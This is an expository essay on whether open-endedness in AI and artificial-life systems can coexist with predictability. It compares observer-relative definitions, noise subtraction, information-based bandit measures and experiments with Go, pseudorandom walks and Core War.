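In all four sequences, the observer already makes the best possible forecast, so all of its error comes from chance. Taking the expectation deals with television static but not with this noise, because this noise builds up with the horizon. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that subtracting an estimate of the noise from the loss may be useful, since in practice one can only estimate an expectation.

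The method they have in mind comes from Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. Their curious agent uses a neural network to predict the next observation and its variance, and its reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance. In one test, networks had to predict the second of two handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained only to reduce squared error kept producing much larger rewards for the random pairs. The network that also predicted variance learned to predict high variance for those pairs, and its rewards for both kinds of pair became equal.

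For the definition of open-endedness, one would subtract the lowest expected loss that anyone with the same history could achieve from the observer's loss, and apply the two conditions to the remainder, or excess loss. The excess loss is zero for every t and T in all four sequences, so they all fail, because the conditions require one loss to be strictly greater than another.

The subtraction has to cover the noise over the whole horizon. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' network estimates only the noise in the next observation, which for the counter is 1. Subtracting 1 from each of the counter's expected losses leaves T − t − 1, which still satisfies both conditions.

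A counter with an unknown drift is still open-ended after the full subtraction. Suppose each step adds a fixed amount c plus noise with variance 1, and the observer estimates c from the average step so far. *Prediction intervals* gives the expected squared error of such a forecast as h + h²/t, where h is the number of steps ahead and t is the number of artifacts seen. Subtracting the noise term, h, leaves an excess loss of h²/t, which comes from the error in the estimated drift, repeated at every step of the forecast. After a hundred artifacts, the excess loss is 0.01 at one step, 1 at ten and 100 at a hundred. The system is open-ended because this loss grows without limit as h increases if the observer stops updating its estimate, and shrinks with every new artifact the observer sees. This time the observer can learn the drift.

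Someone who knew c would have no excess loss. The definition now contains a second, better-informed observer, and novelty is the difference between the two observers' losses. The benchmark must use more information than the first observer has, because otherwise an observer that made the best possible use of its evidence would always match the benchmark, and nothing could ever be novel to it.

The regret in *ROTATE* is already a loss of this kind, measured against an ideal partner, so a teammate with whom nobody could score well adds nothing to it. In practice this partner is another trained network, which may fall short of the ideal. This explains how the measured regret could be negative in one kitchen, which would be impossible with a true best partner. As a check, the researchers used twice the computation to train new partners for five teammates from another kitchen. The new partners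 scored 0.9 points higher on average, but the range was from 29 points lower to 23 points higher. The peaks in regret that such partners are used to measure were only 25 to 50 points.

### What counts as noise

Subtracting noise also requires deciding which errors no observer could avoid. Suppose a system produces the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and an observer always predicts that the last number it saw will repeat. If it stops updating after seeing 100, it keeps predicting 100, so its squared error is 1 on 101 and 10,000 on 200. Its error grows as the count continues, but seeing more numbers reduces its error on any number still to come, so counting is open-ended for this observer under the original definition. Whether counting is still open-ended after the subtraction depends on what "noise" means.

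*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools of thought on what counts as noise. One defines noise as the error that remains after choosing the best prediction within a given class of models. If that class contains only last-value forecasts, the observer's whole error is noise and counting is not novel. The other school does not count an error as noise if a better class of models could remove it, so the observer's whole error is excess loss and counting is open-ended. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the related point that a richer model can often explain what looks random under a simpler one, though quantum events such as radioactive decay are an exception. Even a counter driven by coin tosses would have no noise if a computer generated the tosses and the benchmark had the seed.

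One also cannot identify noise by asking whether more data would remove it. Robin Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with the example of a hidden coin. All the observer's data come from a place where outcomes have nothing to do with the coin, but the question is about another place, where the outcome always matches it. No amount of the usual data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the other place removes it. The observer's excess loss stays at one bit forever when measured against a benchmark that includes the coin's value, but is zero against a benchmark limited to the usual data.

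Learning can look like failure when the benchmark has more information than the observer. In another of Young's examples, the observer has to predict the second of two independent fair coins, and the benchmark also has the result of the first. Initially that result doesn't help, so both have an expected loss of one bit and the excess loss is zero. Both then receive evidence of whether the coins match. This determines the second coin for the benchmark, but the observer still has to guess. The new evidence therefore raises the excess loss from zero to one bit, which violates learnability even though the observer's prediction is no worse. A version of the definition that subtracts noise would need to exclude such cases or relax its learnability condition.

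### What each version rules out

The versions differ both in which of the four sequences they admit and in what they prevent a frozen observer from doing.

| Version | Which of the four pass | What a frozen observer can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | All | Predict everything to come without error |
| Unlimited expected loss | Counter, widening | Keep all its expected errors below some fixed limit |
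| Learnability by probability, δ below one half | None | Same as the original, since only learnability changes |
| Novelty by probability, δ below one half | Counter, widening | Find distant artifacts no harder than nearer ones |
| Average code length, tolerance 0.01 | All except settling | Predict everything to come within the tolerance |
| Code length in whole bits | None | Describe distant artifacts briefly |
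| Noise subtracted | None | Match the better-informed benchmark on everything to come |

All of them allow an observer who keeps learning to predict the next artifact as well as before. For an observer who has seen the previous record, the next complete record of coin tosses contains at most one new bit. For the counter with unknown drift, the excess loss on the next step is 1/t, so the observer's next-step forecasts approach the best possible forecast as t grows. A definition could rule this out only by requiring that errors rise even for an observer who is fully up to date, and the counter would then no longer qualify as open-ended.

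## The view that the conflict is a claim about the world

Creativity and predictability might also conflict because of how creative systems work, however "open-ended" is defined. That would be a claim about the world, and it might hold for some systems and not others. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) treat it as a research question. They ask whether people can predictably control the creativity of "open-ended search", their name for any artificial process that keeps innovating, whether by evolution or by training neural networks.

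### Chaos, history and co-evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. One is chaos, or sensitivity to tiny differences. For example, a sequence can start with a number between 0 and 1 and produce each new number by doubling the last and dropping anything before the decimal point, so that 0.3 leads to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error in the observer's knowledge of the starting number also doubles at each step. An observer who knows the start to within a millionth can no longer predict the numbers after about 20 steps, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more steps. The observer can still safely predict that the sequence will spend half its time above 0.5, because this is true for almost every starting number.

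Another reason is path dependence, where early accidents shape what follows, so early forecasts are poor but later ones can be fairly good. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share is equally likely, so the best forecast has a typical error of 29 percentage points. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the typical error is only 5 points.

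Co-evolution adds to the difficulty of prediction because each participant's success depends on what the others do. In Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites. Designers also influence such systems only indirectly, by choosing the incentives and the environment. Ecoffet and colleagues compare them to the regulator of an economy.

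Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, emphasise that living systems, including societies, change the rules that govern them. They argue that conventional mathematics struggles to model this. But a system with changing rules can still be easy to predict. Suppose a program adds 1 to a total, and after every step rewrites itself to add twice as much next time. The total after n steps is 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. Abramsky and colleagues have a stronger argument about systems that also change how their rules change, which they associate with the most radical kinds of creativity.

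Ecoffet and colleagues think that open-ended search may have "higher-level regularities", meaning patterns that many different histories lead to. The evidence they review from biology is mixed. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not reappear, but they find no straightforward answer in the relevant studies. Breeders who selected foxes for tameness got tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve.

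### New to an observer

If "novel" means "increasingly hard to predict", a study that finds novel systems hard to predict has measured the same thing twice. Testing for a conflict requires a definition of novelty that doesn't mention prediction.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines open-endedness for a process that produces tokens, which can be anything from goals to behaviours. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, it later generates a token that is new to the observer. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct tokens.

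A counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on meets this definition for an observer who treats each number as new because the counter hasn't printed it before. But anyone who knows the rule can name the millionth number in advance, so this definition allows a system to be both open-ended and fully predictable. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, an observer who knows how to count will find nothing new in the counter.

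Sigaud and colleagues are aware of the problem. In their examples, one agent sets itself the goal of counting to ever larger numbers, and another aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum. They write that these cases satisfy only "naive observers", and suggest two remedies.

The first is a more demanding observer, who requires tokens to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new". This works only if the observer has some standard other than surprise. If the observer finds a token interesting only when they failed to predict it, the conflict again holds by definition.

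The second remedy requires new kinds of goals as well as new goals. A robot might first set itself distances to run, then weights to lift, then tunes to play. Sigaud and colleagues concede that the new kinds could be trivial. A program could generate goals that are points on a line, then on a plane, then in three dimensions, and so on, which is as easy to predict as counting.

### Changes to the model

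In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) instead grade novelty by how much of an observer's description of a system has to change. The description has two layers, a model that lists the kinds of things in the system and a metamodel that supplies the concepts for building such models.

| Type of novelty | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | A value within the model | A finch's beak gets larger |
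| Innovation | The model | A new species enters an ecosystem |
| Emergence | The metamodel | Single cells first form a multicellular organism |

Only innovation and emergence count towards open-endedness, not variation. One of the paper's examples of variation is a variable x changing from 4 to 5, so the counter no longer qualifies.

The types depend on the choice of model. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that an extinction is an innovation if the modeller deletes the species from the model, but a variation if the modeller keeps it with a population of zero. Similarly, suppose a program records one measurement and adds another every hundred steps. Each addition is an innovation to someone whose model has a fixed list of measurements, but a perfectly predictable variation to someone whose model includes the length of the list as a variable.

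This definition therefore depends on prediction more than it seems to. A model can't forecast a change it has no terms for, and once the modeller adds those terms, the same kind of change becomes variation. But other forecasts are still possible. An economist who can't name next year's inventions may be able to estimate how many there will be.

Banzhaf and colleagues ask whether it is contradictory to speak of "rules" of open-endedness, since rules exclude possibilities. Their own analysis includes such a rule. If every entity consists of 100 entities from the level below, and none of them share parts, then one entity at level 6 uses up a trillion entities at the bottom level. A simulation with only a trillion bottom-level entities therefore can't reach level 7. An observer can predict this without knowing what the entities at level 6 will be like.

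### Adaptation and complexity

Artificial-life researchers often identify open-ended evolution by its hallmarks. The *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports substantial agreement on the hallmarks but less on the mechanisms behind them. It emphasises continuing adaptive novelty and growth in complexity. The word "adaptive" matters because novelty alone is easy to produce. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) notes that novelty search, an algorithm that rewards solutions for differing from earlier ones, produces novelty without any evident adaptive pressure.

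Researchers often measure adaptation with activity statistics, which Mark Bedau proposed in 1998. As *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* explains, researchers track the population of each species in a simulation, then run a "neutral shadow" of the same simulation with natural selection turned off. Suppose a species has 50 members for 100 generations, for a total of 5,000, and chance alone produces 800 in the shadow run. The remaining 4,200 is evidence of adaptation. A system passes the test for unbounded evolution only if new adaptive activity keeps appearing. The fossil record since multicellular life appeared passes this test, but the simulation Tierra does not.

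None of these steps involves a forecast, so researchers could use activity statistics alongside a separate measure of predictability. But *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) objects that these statistics don't show whether new activity builds on earlier innovations or merely recombines them. Banzhaf and colleagues note that a few simulations have passed the test even though their long-term evolution is far less diverse and complex than nature's. Channon and colleagues recommend supplementing general measures with ones designed for the system being studied.

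Even a simple model may meet the usual criteria. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, describes one by Hintze in which agents walk across a grid. Each agent's genome is a list of instructions to go left, right or forward, and an agent earns more points for squares that few others cross. Hintze found that the complexity of the genomes, measured by their compressed size, and the differences between runs both grew exponentially. Hintze claimed that the model met all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution, but noted that the agents' behaviour was underwhelming.

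Taylor disputes this claim, arguing that the model can only explore a fixed space of possibilities. Its three instructions always mean the same thing, and nothing an agent does can open up new kinds of action. The model is still informative about prediction, because if the runs follow similar growth curves, an observer could forecast how complex the genomes will be without being able to forecast any particular genome. The growing differences between runs are weaker evidence of unpredictability than they seem, since two long genomes can differ in more places than two short ones.

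*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) defines open-endedness by complexity alone. In its basic definition, a deterministic system is open-ended if, for every time t, it is more complex at some later time than at t. This resembles the novelty condition, with complexity in place of prediction error. For many measures of complexity, a program that lists all possible strings in order meets this definition, and it is no harder to predict than counting.

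They therefore propose a stronger definition, in which complexity may not fall far once it has risen. They combine this with measures that give low scores to random strings, and prove that no algorithm can then work out all the times at which the system will be adapted to its environment. Such an algorithm would also provide a simple recipe for the system's states at those times, so their complexity couldn't keep growing as the definition requires.

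This unpredictability is a theorem, derived from a definition that doesn't involve observers or surprise. But the theorem concerns one particular question. The system is deterministic and computable, so anyone with enough time can find its state at step one million by running it. Whether biological evolution or any AI system meets the stronger definition is an empirical question.

### Discoveries that pay

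Zhu and Van Roy object that a stream of novel and learnable artifacts doesn't ensure that an agent is getting better at anything. The coin-driven counter, for example, meets both conditions set by Hughes and colleagues, but nothing in it improves. Zhu and Van Roy instead measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward.

They work with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action with an unknown average payoff. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the chosen action. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

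$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here r̄<sub>θ</sub>(A) is the average reward from action A, and I(θ; A) is the information the action carries about the environment. The formula gives the smallest value of I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing actions that earn at least ρ on average. In an open-ended environment, some agent can make this minimum grow, on average, in proportion to time.

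Ordinary bandit problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, three bits are enough to name the best one. If the machines' payoffs are exact decimals without noise, a single pull can reveal infinitely many digits, but almost none of them help the agent choose. In the endless row of slot machines, an agent can try a million machines in a million pulls, and about 20 bits are enough to name the best of them. For a billion machines, about 30 bits are enough.

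The "insatiable" bandit is Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches. The agent collects the total payoff of the switches it turns on. The payoffs follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so most switches reduce the total. An agent that knows the payoffs of the first m switches can collect about 0.083m by turning on those with positive payoffs. One unit of reward takes about 12 switches, and specifying which of those 12 to turn on takes 7.6 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every method needs at least about 2.9 bits per unit of reward. More reward always requires more information, so this environment passes.

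The agent still has to look for this information at the right pace. If it considered the whole row at once, it would turn on infinitely many untested switches, each of which loses 1 on average. If it only considered the first hundred, it could never use more than 100 bits. Zhu and Van Roy's agent works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and considers more switches in each block than in the one before. The designer sets this schedule in advance, so anyone can know how many switches the agent will be considering at the millionth step.

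Much else about the insatiable bandit is predictable from the start. The best setting of the first 1,200 switches earns about 100, with a typical error of 9. The best setting of the first 120,000 earns about 10,000, with a typical error of 91, so the error falls from 9% of the total to less than 1%. If the artifacts are these totals, they count as open-ended under the original definition when error is squared, because a frozen observer's error keeps growing. They don't when error is measured as a percentage, because distant totals eventually become easier to predict.

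But the agent's actions can't be fully predictable. If A<sub>t</sub> is the agent's action at time t and R<sub>t+1</sub> is the resulting reward, then

$$H(A_t) \ge I(\theta;A_t) \ge B_{\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}]}$$

The first inequality is a standard fact about entropy, and the second comes from Zhu and Van Roy. Here the entropy, H, is the lowest expected logarithmic loss a designer can achieve by forecasting the action before the first step. If the bit-equivalent grows without limit, this loss must too. The agent's full setting of the switches becomes harder to predict because it involves more and more of them, although no single payoff becomes harder to predict.

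This definition therefore still depends on an observer, the designer. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as random to represent the designer's uncertainty before the agent starts, and the bit-equivalent depends on that uncertainty. If the designer knew every payoff, the agent would need no more information, and the environment would not be open-ended. If the designer knew only that the payoffs repeated after every hundred switches, 63 bits would be enough for any reward, because the agent could turn on more and more copies of the good ones. The same switches can therefore be open-ended for one designer and not for another. Unlike the original definition, this one counts only ignorance that reduces the agent's reward.

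The definition currently covers only bandit problems, not environments that change over time or respond to what the agent does. It also includes a variant in which the total payoff passes through a curve that keeps the reward below 1. A simple agent gets within 0.00004 of this limit, on average, by the 200th step. Each further improvement requires more information, so the environment is still open-ended, but a forecaster who always predicts a reward of almost exactly 1 will hardly ever be wrong.

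### The problem of trivial systems

Someone who thinks unpredictability belongs in the definition of open-endedness can point to trivial cases. A counter, a program that lists every string, and an agent already very close to its maximum each qualify as open-ended under some definition that doesn't mention prediction, but few people would call any of them creative. Perhaps they lack surprise, and a definition without unpredictability leaves out what makes evolution different from counting.

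Adding unpredictability doesn't exclude trivial systems either, as the coin-driven counter shows. A program that prints random strings is also hard to predict, but it is no more creative than one that prints strings in order. So the ordinary counter's triviality can't be due only to its predictability.

A definition can also exclude the ordinary counter without mentioning prediction. It could require adaptation, since the number 101 does nothing that 100 didn't do, or what Taylor calls "door-opening" states, which give access to a larger space of possibilities. If systems that meet such requirements all turn out to be hard to predict, as Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved for their stronger definition, that would be a discovery about those systems.

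Researchers still have no agreed measure to settle which requirement is best. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on the definition of open-ended evolution, and *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) finds none on a "gold-standard" quantitative measure. Researchers can still run an experiment without an agreed measure if they choose their own measure of novelty beforehand and don't base it on forecast errors.

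### What would show a trade-off

Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a while and then splitting it into several copies with different random seeds. The copies share a history, so any differences between them arise after the split. If researchers describe each outcome with a number, the variance among many copies estimates the irreducible noise for anyone who knows the shared history but not the seeds. Applied to the urn, this method would recover the typical errors of 29 and 5 percentage points. For a chaotic system without random seeds, researchers would have to change each copy's starting state slightly, or the copies would remain identical.

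Differences between copies don't show that creativity caused them, because random mutations would make populations drift apart even if nothing useful evolved. The neutral shadow from activity statistics, a version of the system without natural selection, could serve as a control. If copies with selection diverge no more than copies without it, adaptation isn't making the system harder to predict, and if they diverge less, selection is making it easier to predict.

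Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest varying the conditions of a search widely to find ways of steering it. The same experiments could test for a trade-off between novelty and predictability if researchers measured both adaptive novelty and forecast error for each combination of mutation rate, selection pressure and environment. A trade-off would mean that, among the best settings, more novelty always comes with larger errors. A single setting with sustained novelty and accurate forecasts would refute the claim that the two can never occur together, though they might still conflict in most systems.

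The result could depend on what is being forecast. In the insatiable bandit, predicting the agent's full setting of the switches gets harder without limit, while predicting the best total gets easier in percentage terms. Researchers who measured only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. They would need to test forecasts at several levels of detail, such as an exact genome, the type of organism, and the overall rate of innovation.

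*Digital Red Queen* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It uses Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. A large language model evolves a program that can beat an initial one, then continues the arms race over further rounds. With more rounds, the programs cope with a wider range of opponents, and programs from independent runs behave more alike. The paper compares this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

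Ecoffet and colleagues thought co-evolution was one of the processes that might prevent prediction, yet here it seems to make one kind of forecast easier. Someone who has watched several runs should have a fair idea of how the programs in the next one will behave. But the runs may be converging because the programs are running out of new strategies, in which case they have become more predictable by becoming less novel. To find out, researchers would need to measure adaptive novelty in the same runs. If it continued while the runs converged, creativity and predictability would be compatible in this system. If it stopped, the result would support a trade-off between them.

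## The view that a stronger observer can forecast what surprises a weaker one

"Open-ended" arguably describes a relation between a system and an observer, just as "foreign" describes a relation between a person and a country. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness "from the perspective of an observer", so a claim that a system is open-ended is incomplete unless it names the observer. A system could then be open-ended for one observer while another predicts everything it does. "Predictable open-endedness" would be a contradiction only if both words referred to the same observer.

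### Too weak, too strong and in between

Hughes and colleagues illustrate their definition with a system that designs aircraft. Of three observers, the system is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and learns from them. A mouse may also find them novel, but it can't grasp the principles behind them and so learns nothing. A superintelligent alien could understand every design but might find none of them novel, because it already knows so much about the subject.

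Go has the same range of observers. An average player eventually can no longer learn from AlphaZero, an expert keeps learning from it, and an oracle finds nothing new in it. An observer can therefore be too weak or too strong to find a system open-ended, so a stronger observer sometimes finds a system open-ended when a weaker one doesn't. Hughes and colleagues expect this of superhuman AI, which may have a better memory than people and so may still judge itself open-ended when people no longer do.

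The alien can find the designs learnable only if it still makes some mistakes, because an observer that predicts perfectly cannot reduce its loss any further. The designs therefore meet neither condition for a perfect forecaster.

An oracle that plays Go perfectly may still be unable to predict AlphaZero's win rate against it. If the scoring rules exclude draws, one colour always wins with perfect play, and the oracle can predict that it will win every game it plays with that colour. With the other colour, it wins only if AlphaZero makes a mistake, so the result depends on how good AlphaZero has become, which the oracle can't work out from knowing perfect play. The claim that the oracle never finds novelty therefore needs a further assumption, such as that it always has the winning colour.

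An oracle that knows perfect play might be worse at predicting AlphaZero's next move than a professional player who had studied the program's games. Several moves may win equally well, and knowing perfect play doesn't help predict which mistakes a half-trained program will make. To say that one observer is stronger than another, we have to specify what they are predicting and how we score their errors.

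### A walk with a hidden seed

A variation on the coin-driven counter gives an exact example. A pseudorandom generator replaces the coin. This is a program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a long series of steps of plus or minus 1. Two observers know the program, but only one knows the seed.

The best prediction for the observer without the seed is that the counter will stay where it is. Under squared error, its expected loss is T − t, as it was with a real coin, so after 100 steps its expected loss on the position a million steps later is a million. The seed-holder runs the program ahead of time and has zero loss on every artifact. The counter is therefore open-ended for the observer without the seed but completely predictable for the seed-holder.

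The expected loss here is an average over many copies of the system, each with its own seed, and the seed-holder knows all the seeds. If every copy had the same seed, they would all produce the same walk, the weaker observer's error would rise and fall with that walk, and strict learnability would fail. A generator with finite memory eventually repeats itself, so the example works over a very long horizon but not forever.

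A fixed program may be as hard to predict as a coin toss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that cryptographers call a pseudorandom generator good if, without the seed, no method that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist.

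An observer with enough computing power can find the seed without being told it, by trying every possible seed and keeping the one that reproduces the steps so far. A 20-bit seed has about a million possible values, which a laptop can check in seconds, and 40 steps are almost always enough to identify the right one. This counter is therefore not open-ended to an observer with a laptop. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

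The seed-holder can show that it can predict the counter without revealing its forecasts in advance. It writes down the next 20 steps and seals them in an envelope, which the weaker observer opens after the steps have happened. The chance of guessing all 20 correctly is about one in a million, so if all 20 are correct, the weaker observer has good evidence that someone can predict the counter, although it still can't do so itself.

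One example like this is enough to show that a system can be open-ended for A and predictable for B. But it gives little support for the claim that every open-ended system has an observer who can predict it, because the example uses a hand-picked system with a secret that someone could know.

### Why observers do not form a single ranking

For a given system and loss function, one observer is stronger than another if its expected loss is never higher and is sometimes lower. The observer who holds the seed is stronger in this sense. But in many pairs of observers, each has a lower expected loss on some artifacts, so neither is stronger.

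Miller and Jhala (2019) treat the perception of creativity as the subjective judgement of an observer with more or less knowledge of the domain. Hughes and colleagues also mention prior knowledge, but add that observers differ in their cognitive abilities and in the timescales they consider. Someone can be ahead in one of these respects and behind in another, so observers don't always fit on a single scale from novice to expert. Even two people who differ only in what they know may each know something useful that the other doesn't.

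For example, suppose a walker moves across a map. Each step takes the walker 1 metre east or west, and step k also takes them √k/10 metres north or south, so the north–south movements start small and slowly get larger. Two separate generators choose the directions, each with its own seed, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. This table gives the expected losses at the start of the walk.

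| What the observer knows | 10 steps ahead | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither seed | 10.55 | 150.5 | 6,005 |
| East–west seed | 0.55 | 50.5 | 5,005 |
| North–south seed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both seeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer with the east–west seed makes better forecasts up to 198 steps ahead, the two are equal at 199, and the observer with the north–south seed is better after that. Each is stronger than someone who knows neither seed, but neither is stronger than the other. The walk is open-ended for both of them, yet they could predict it perfectly if they shared their seeds. So a system can be open-ended for every member of a group but not for the group as a whole.

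In Go, stronger players don't always know more about which strategies work. Hughes and colleagues report that researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. An amateur who knows such a strategy can predict that the program will lose to it, while a much better player who has never heard of it would probably expect the program to win.

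The choice of loss can also reverse a ranking. If the walker's observers cared only about how far east the walker was, the observer with the east–west seed would make no errors, and the walk would no longer be open-ended to it. Anyone who needs a forecaster therefore has to decide which features matter and how far ahead to look before asking who is best. A regulator might reasonably consult one forecaster about next week and another about next year.

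### What happens when the stronger observer shares its forecasts

If the seed-holder reveals the seed, the other observer's expected loss drops to zero. The system is then no longer open-ended for that observer, even though the counter runs exactly as before.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in finance. It uses a measure from Finzi and colleagues called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of financial crises because it receives only the simulated prices and has to infer the patterns in them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the amount left to learn from those prices can drop sharply.

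Code is less useful than a forecast to a recipient who can't run it. The rules of Go are short and public, but nobody could use them to write down AlphaZero's strategies in advance. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the whole grid, but one with less can't, and does better to learn which larger patterns appear and how they move. This second observer would still have plenty to discover after being told the rules.

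A single exact forecast can end open-endedness by the letter of the definition, even though nearly all the uncertainty about the distant future remains. Suppose the seed-holder reveals only where the counter will be at step 1,000. From the start of the walk, the other observer's expected error falls from 500 to 250 for step 500, from 1,000 to zero for step 1,000, and from 2,000 to 1,000 for step 2,000. Errors on distant artifacts still grow without limit, so novelty holds. But strict learnability fails, because the observer already knows where the counter will be at step 1,000 and so learns nothing about step 2,000 from watching the first 999 steps. If the forecast contained some random error, both conditions would still hold.

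Revealing future artifacts to an observer can make a system less open-ended for them, but explaining past artifacts can make it more so. Hughes and colleagues write that systems remain open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. If an expert's commentary helped the average player learn from AlphaZero's later policies, the system could become open-ended for that player again. Hughes and colleagues want AI systems to keep human observers informed in this way, because people need to understand the systems to oversee them.

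All of this assumes that the observer is outside the system. Hughes and colleagues require that the observer can't intervene, and use the term "proxy observer" for one whose feedback helps improve the system. AlphaGo is an example, since it learns by playing against itself. In *ROTATE*, the generator designs teammates that target the agent's current weaknesses. If someone told the agent how to cooperate with the next ten teammates, the generator would design different ones, and the forecasts would be wrong. Similarly, a research lab might abandon a paper after reading a rival's prediction of it. In such cases, sharing a forecast changes the artifacts as well as the observer.

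### Emergence and creativity as relations

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute about emergence. Some thought that certain properties of wholes, such as the liquidity of water, were by nature impossible to predict from the parts. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, replied that a property is emergent only relative to a theory and a set of facts about the parts, when nobody can deduce the property from them. If scientists find a better theory, liquidity may stop being emergent even though water hasn't changed.

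Hempel and Oppenheim define emergence relative to a theory instead of an observer, so it differs slightly from unpredictability to an observer. It depends on whether a pattern can be deduced from the theory, regardless of whether anyone has time to carry out the deduction. Every pattern in the Game of Life follows from the rules and starting position, so no pattern is emergent relative to them, even if a person who knows both can't work out what will happen.

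Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, draw a related distinction using the Game of Life. Programmers build the game from a model that contains only cells and their neighbours and doesn't change during a run. Scientists analyse the same run with a model that can acquire new concepts, such as "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. The run therefore produces novelty relative to the scientists' model but not the programmers'. Banzhaf and colleagues doubt that such a simulation can produce this kind of novelty indefinitely, because its code can't directly use the new patterns.

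The philosopher Margaret Boden made a comparable distinction about creativity. As *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* explains, an idea can be new to the person who has it, or historically new, meaning that no one has had it before. A child who works out a proof that mathematicians have known for centuries is creative only in the personal sense. A teacher who knows the proof may be able to predict the child's next step, but this doesn't diminish the child's achievement.

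Artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor applied Boden's distinction to model-based types of novelty. If scientists judge novelty relative to their current model, a major transition in evolution counts as emergent only the first time, because they then add it to the model. Taylor suggested using the model they had when the system started instead. In terms of the Hughes definition, this replaces an observer that keeps updating its model with one whose model stays fixed from the start.

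One objection to this view is that no observer, however strong, can forecast an invention in detail. Karl Popper, and later Alasdair MacIntyre, argued that someone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel would have to say what a wheel is, and would then already have invented it. Hughes and colleagues, citing the physicist David Deutsch, also refer to "the inherent unpredictability of knowledge creation". But the argument shows only that a detailed forecast of an invention must contain the invention. The alien can make such a forecast because it has known the designs all along, though they are still new to the student. The argument does imply that nobody can forecast a historically new idea in full, since a correct forecast would itself be the first occurrence of the idea. Less detailed forecasts are still possible, because someone can predict that batteries will be a third lighter in ten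 years without knowing how to make such a battery.

### Whether relative means subjective

If different observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended, it may seem that no one can measure open-endedness objectively. Hughes and colleagues associate this worry with Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros, and with Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham. They reply that the definition "becomes objective given any fixed observer", since researchers can then prove theorems and run experiments. (They also appeal to Solomonoff induction to argue that reasonable observers would eventually agree.)

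The reply is right about subjectivity. Speed is also relative, since a passenger sitting still on a train is moving quickly past the station, but anyone can measure it once they agree on a reference point. Likewise, people who otherwise disagree could agree that the counter is open-ended to an observer without the seed and not to one with it. Switching to Zhu and Van Roy's definition would not help either, because it is relative to the designer's initial knowledge.

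Keeping a human observer fixed is harder than keeping a program fixed. Researchers can save a copy of a program after it has seen 10, 20 or 30 artifacts and test each copy on the same later ones, but they can't copy a person, who will learn from every artifact they see during the test. One solution is to use different people for different stages. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 Go players of similar ability into four groups, which study the first 10, 20, 30 or 40 of AlphaZero's policies. Before seeing any answers, everyone predicts how policies 41 to 60 will play in the same set of positions. The average errors form a table like the one for the coin-driven counter. If errors within each group keep reaching new highs for later policies, that is evidence of novelty. If the groups that studied more policies make smaller errors on every later policy, that is evidence of learnability.

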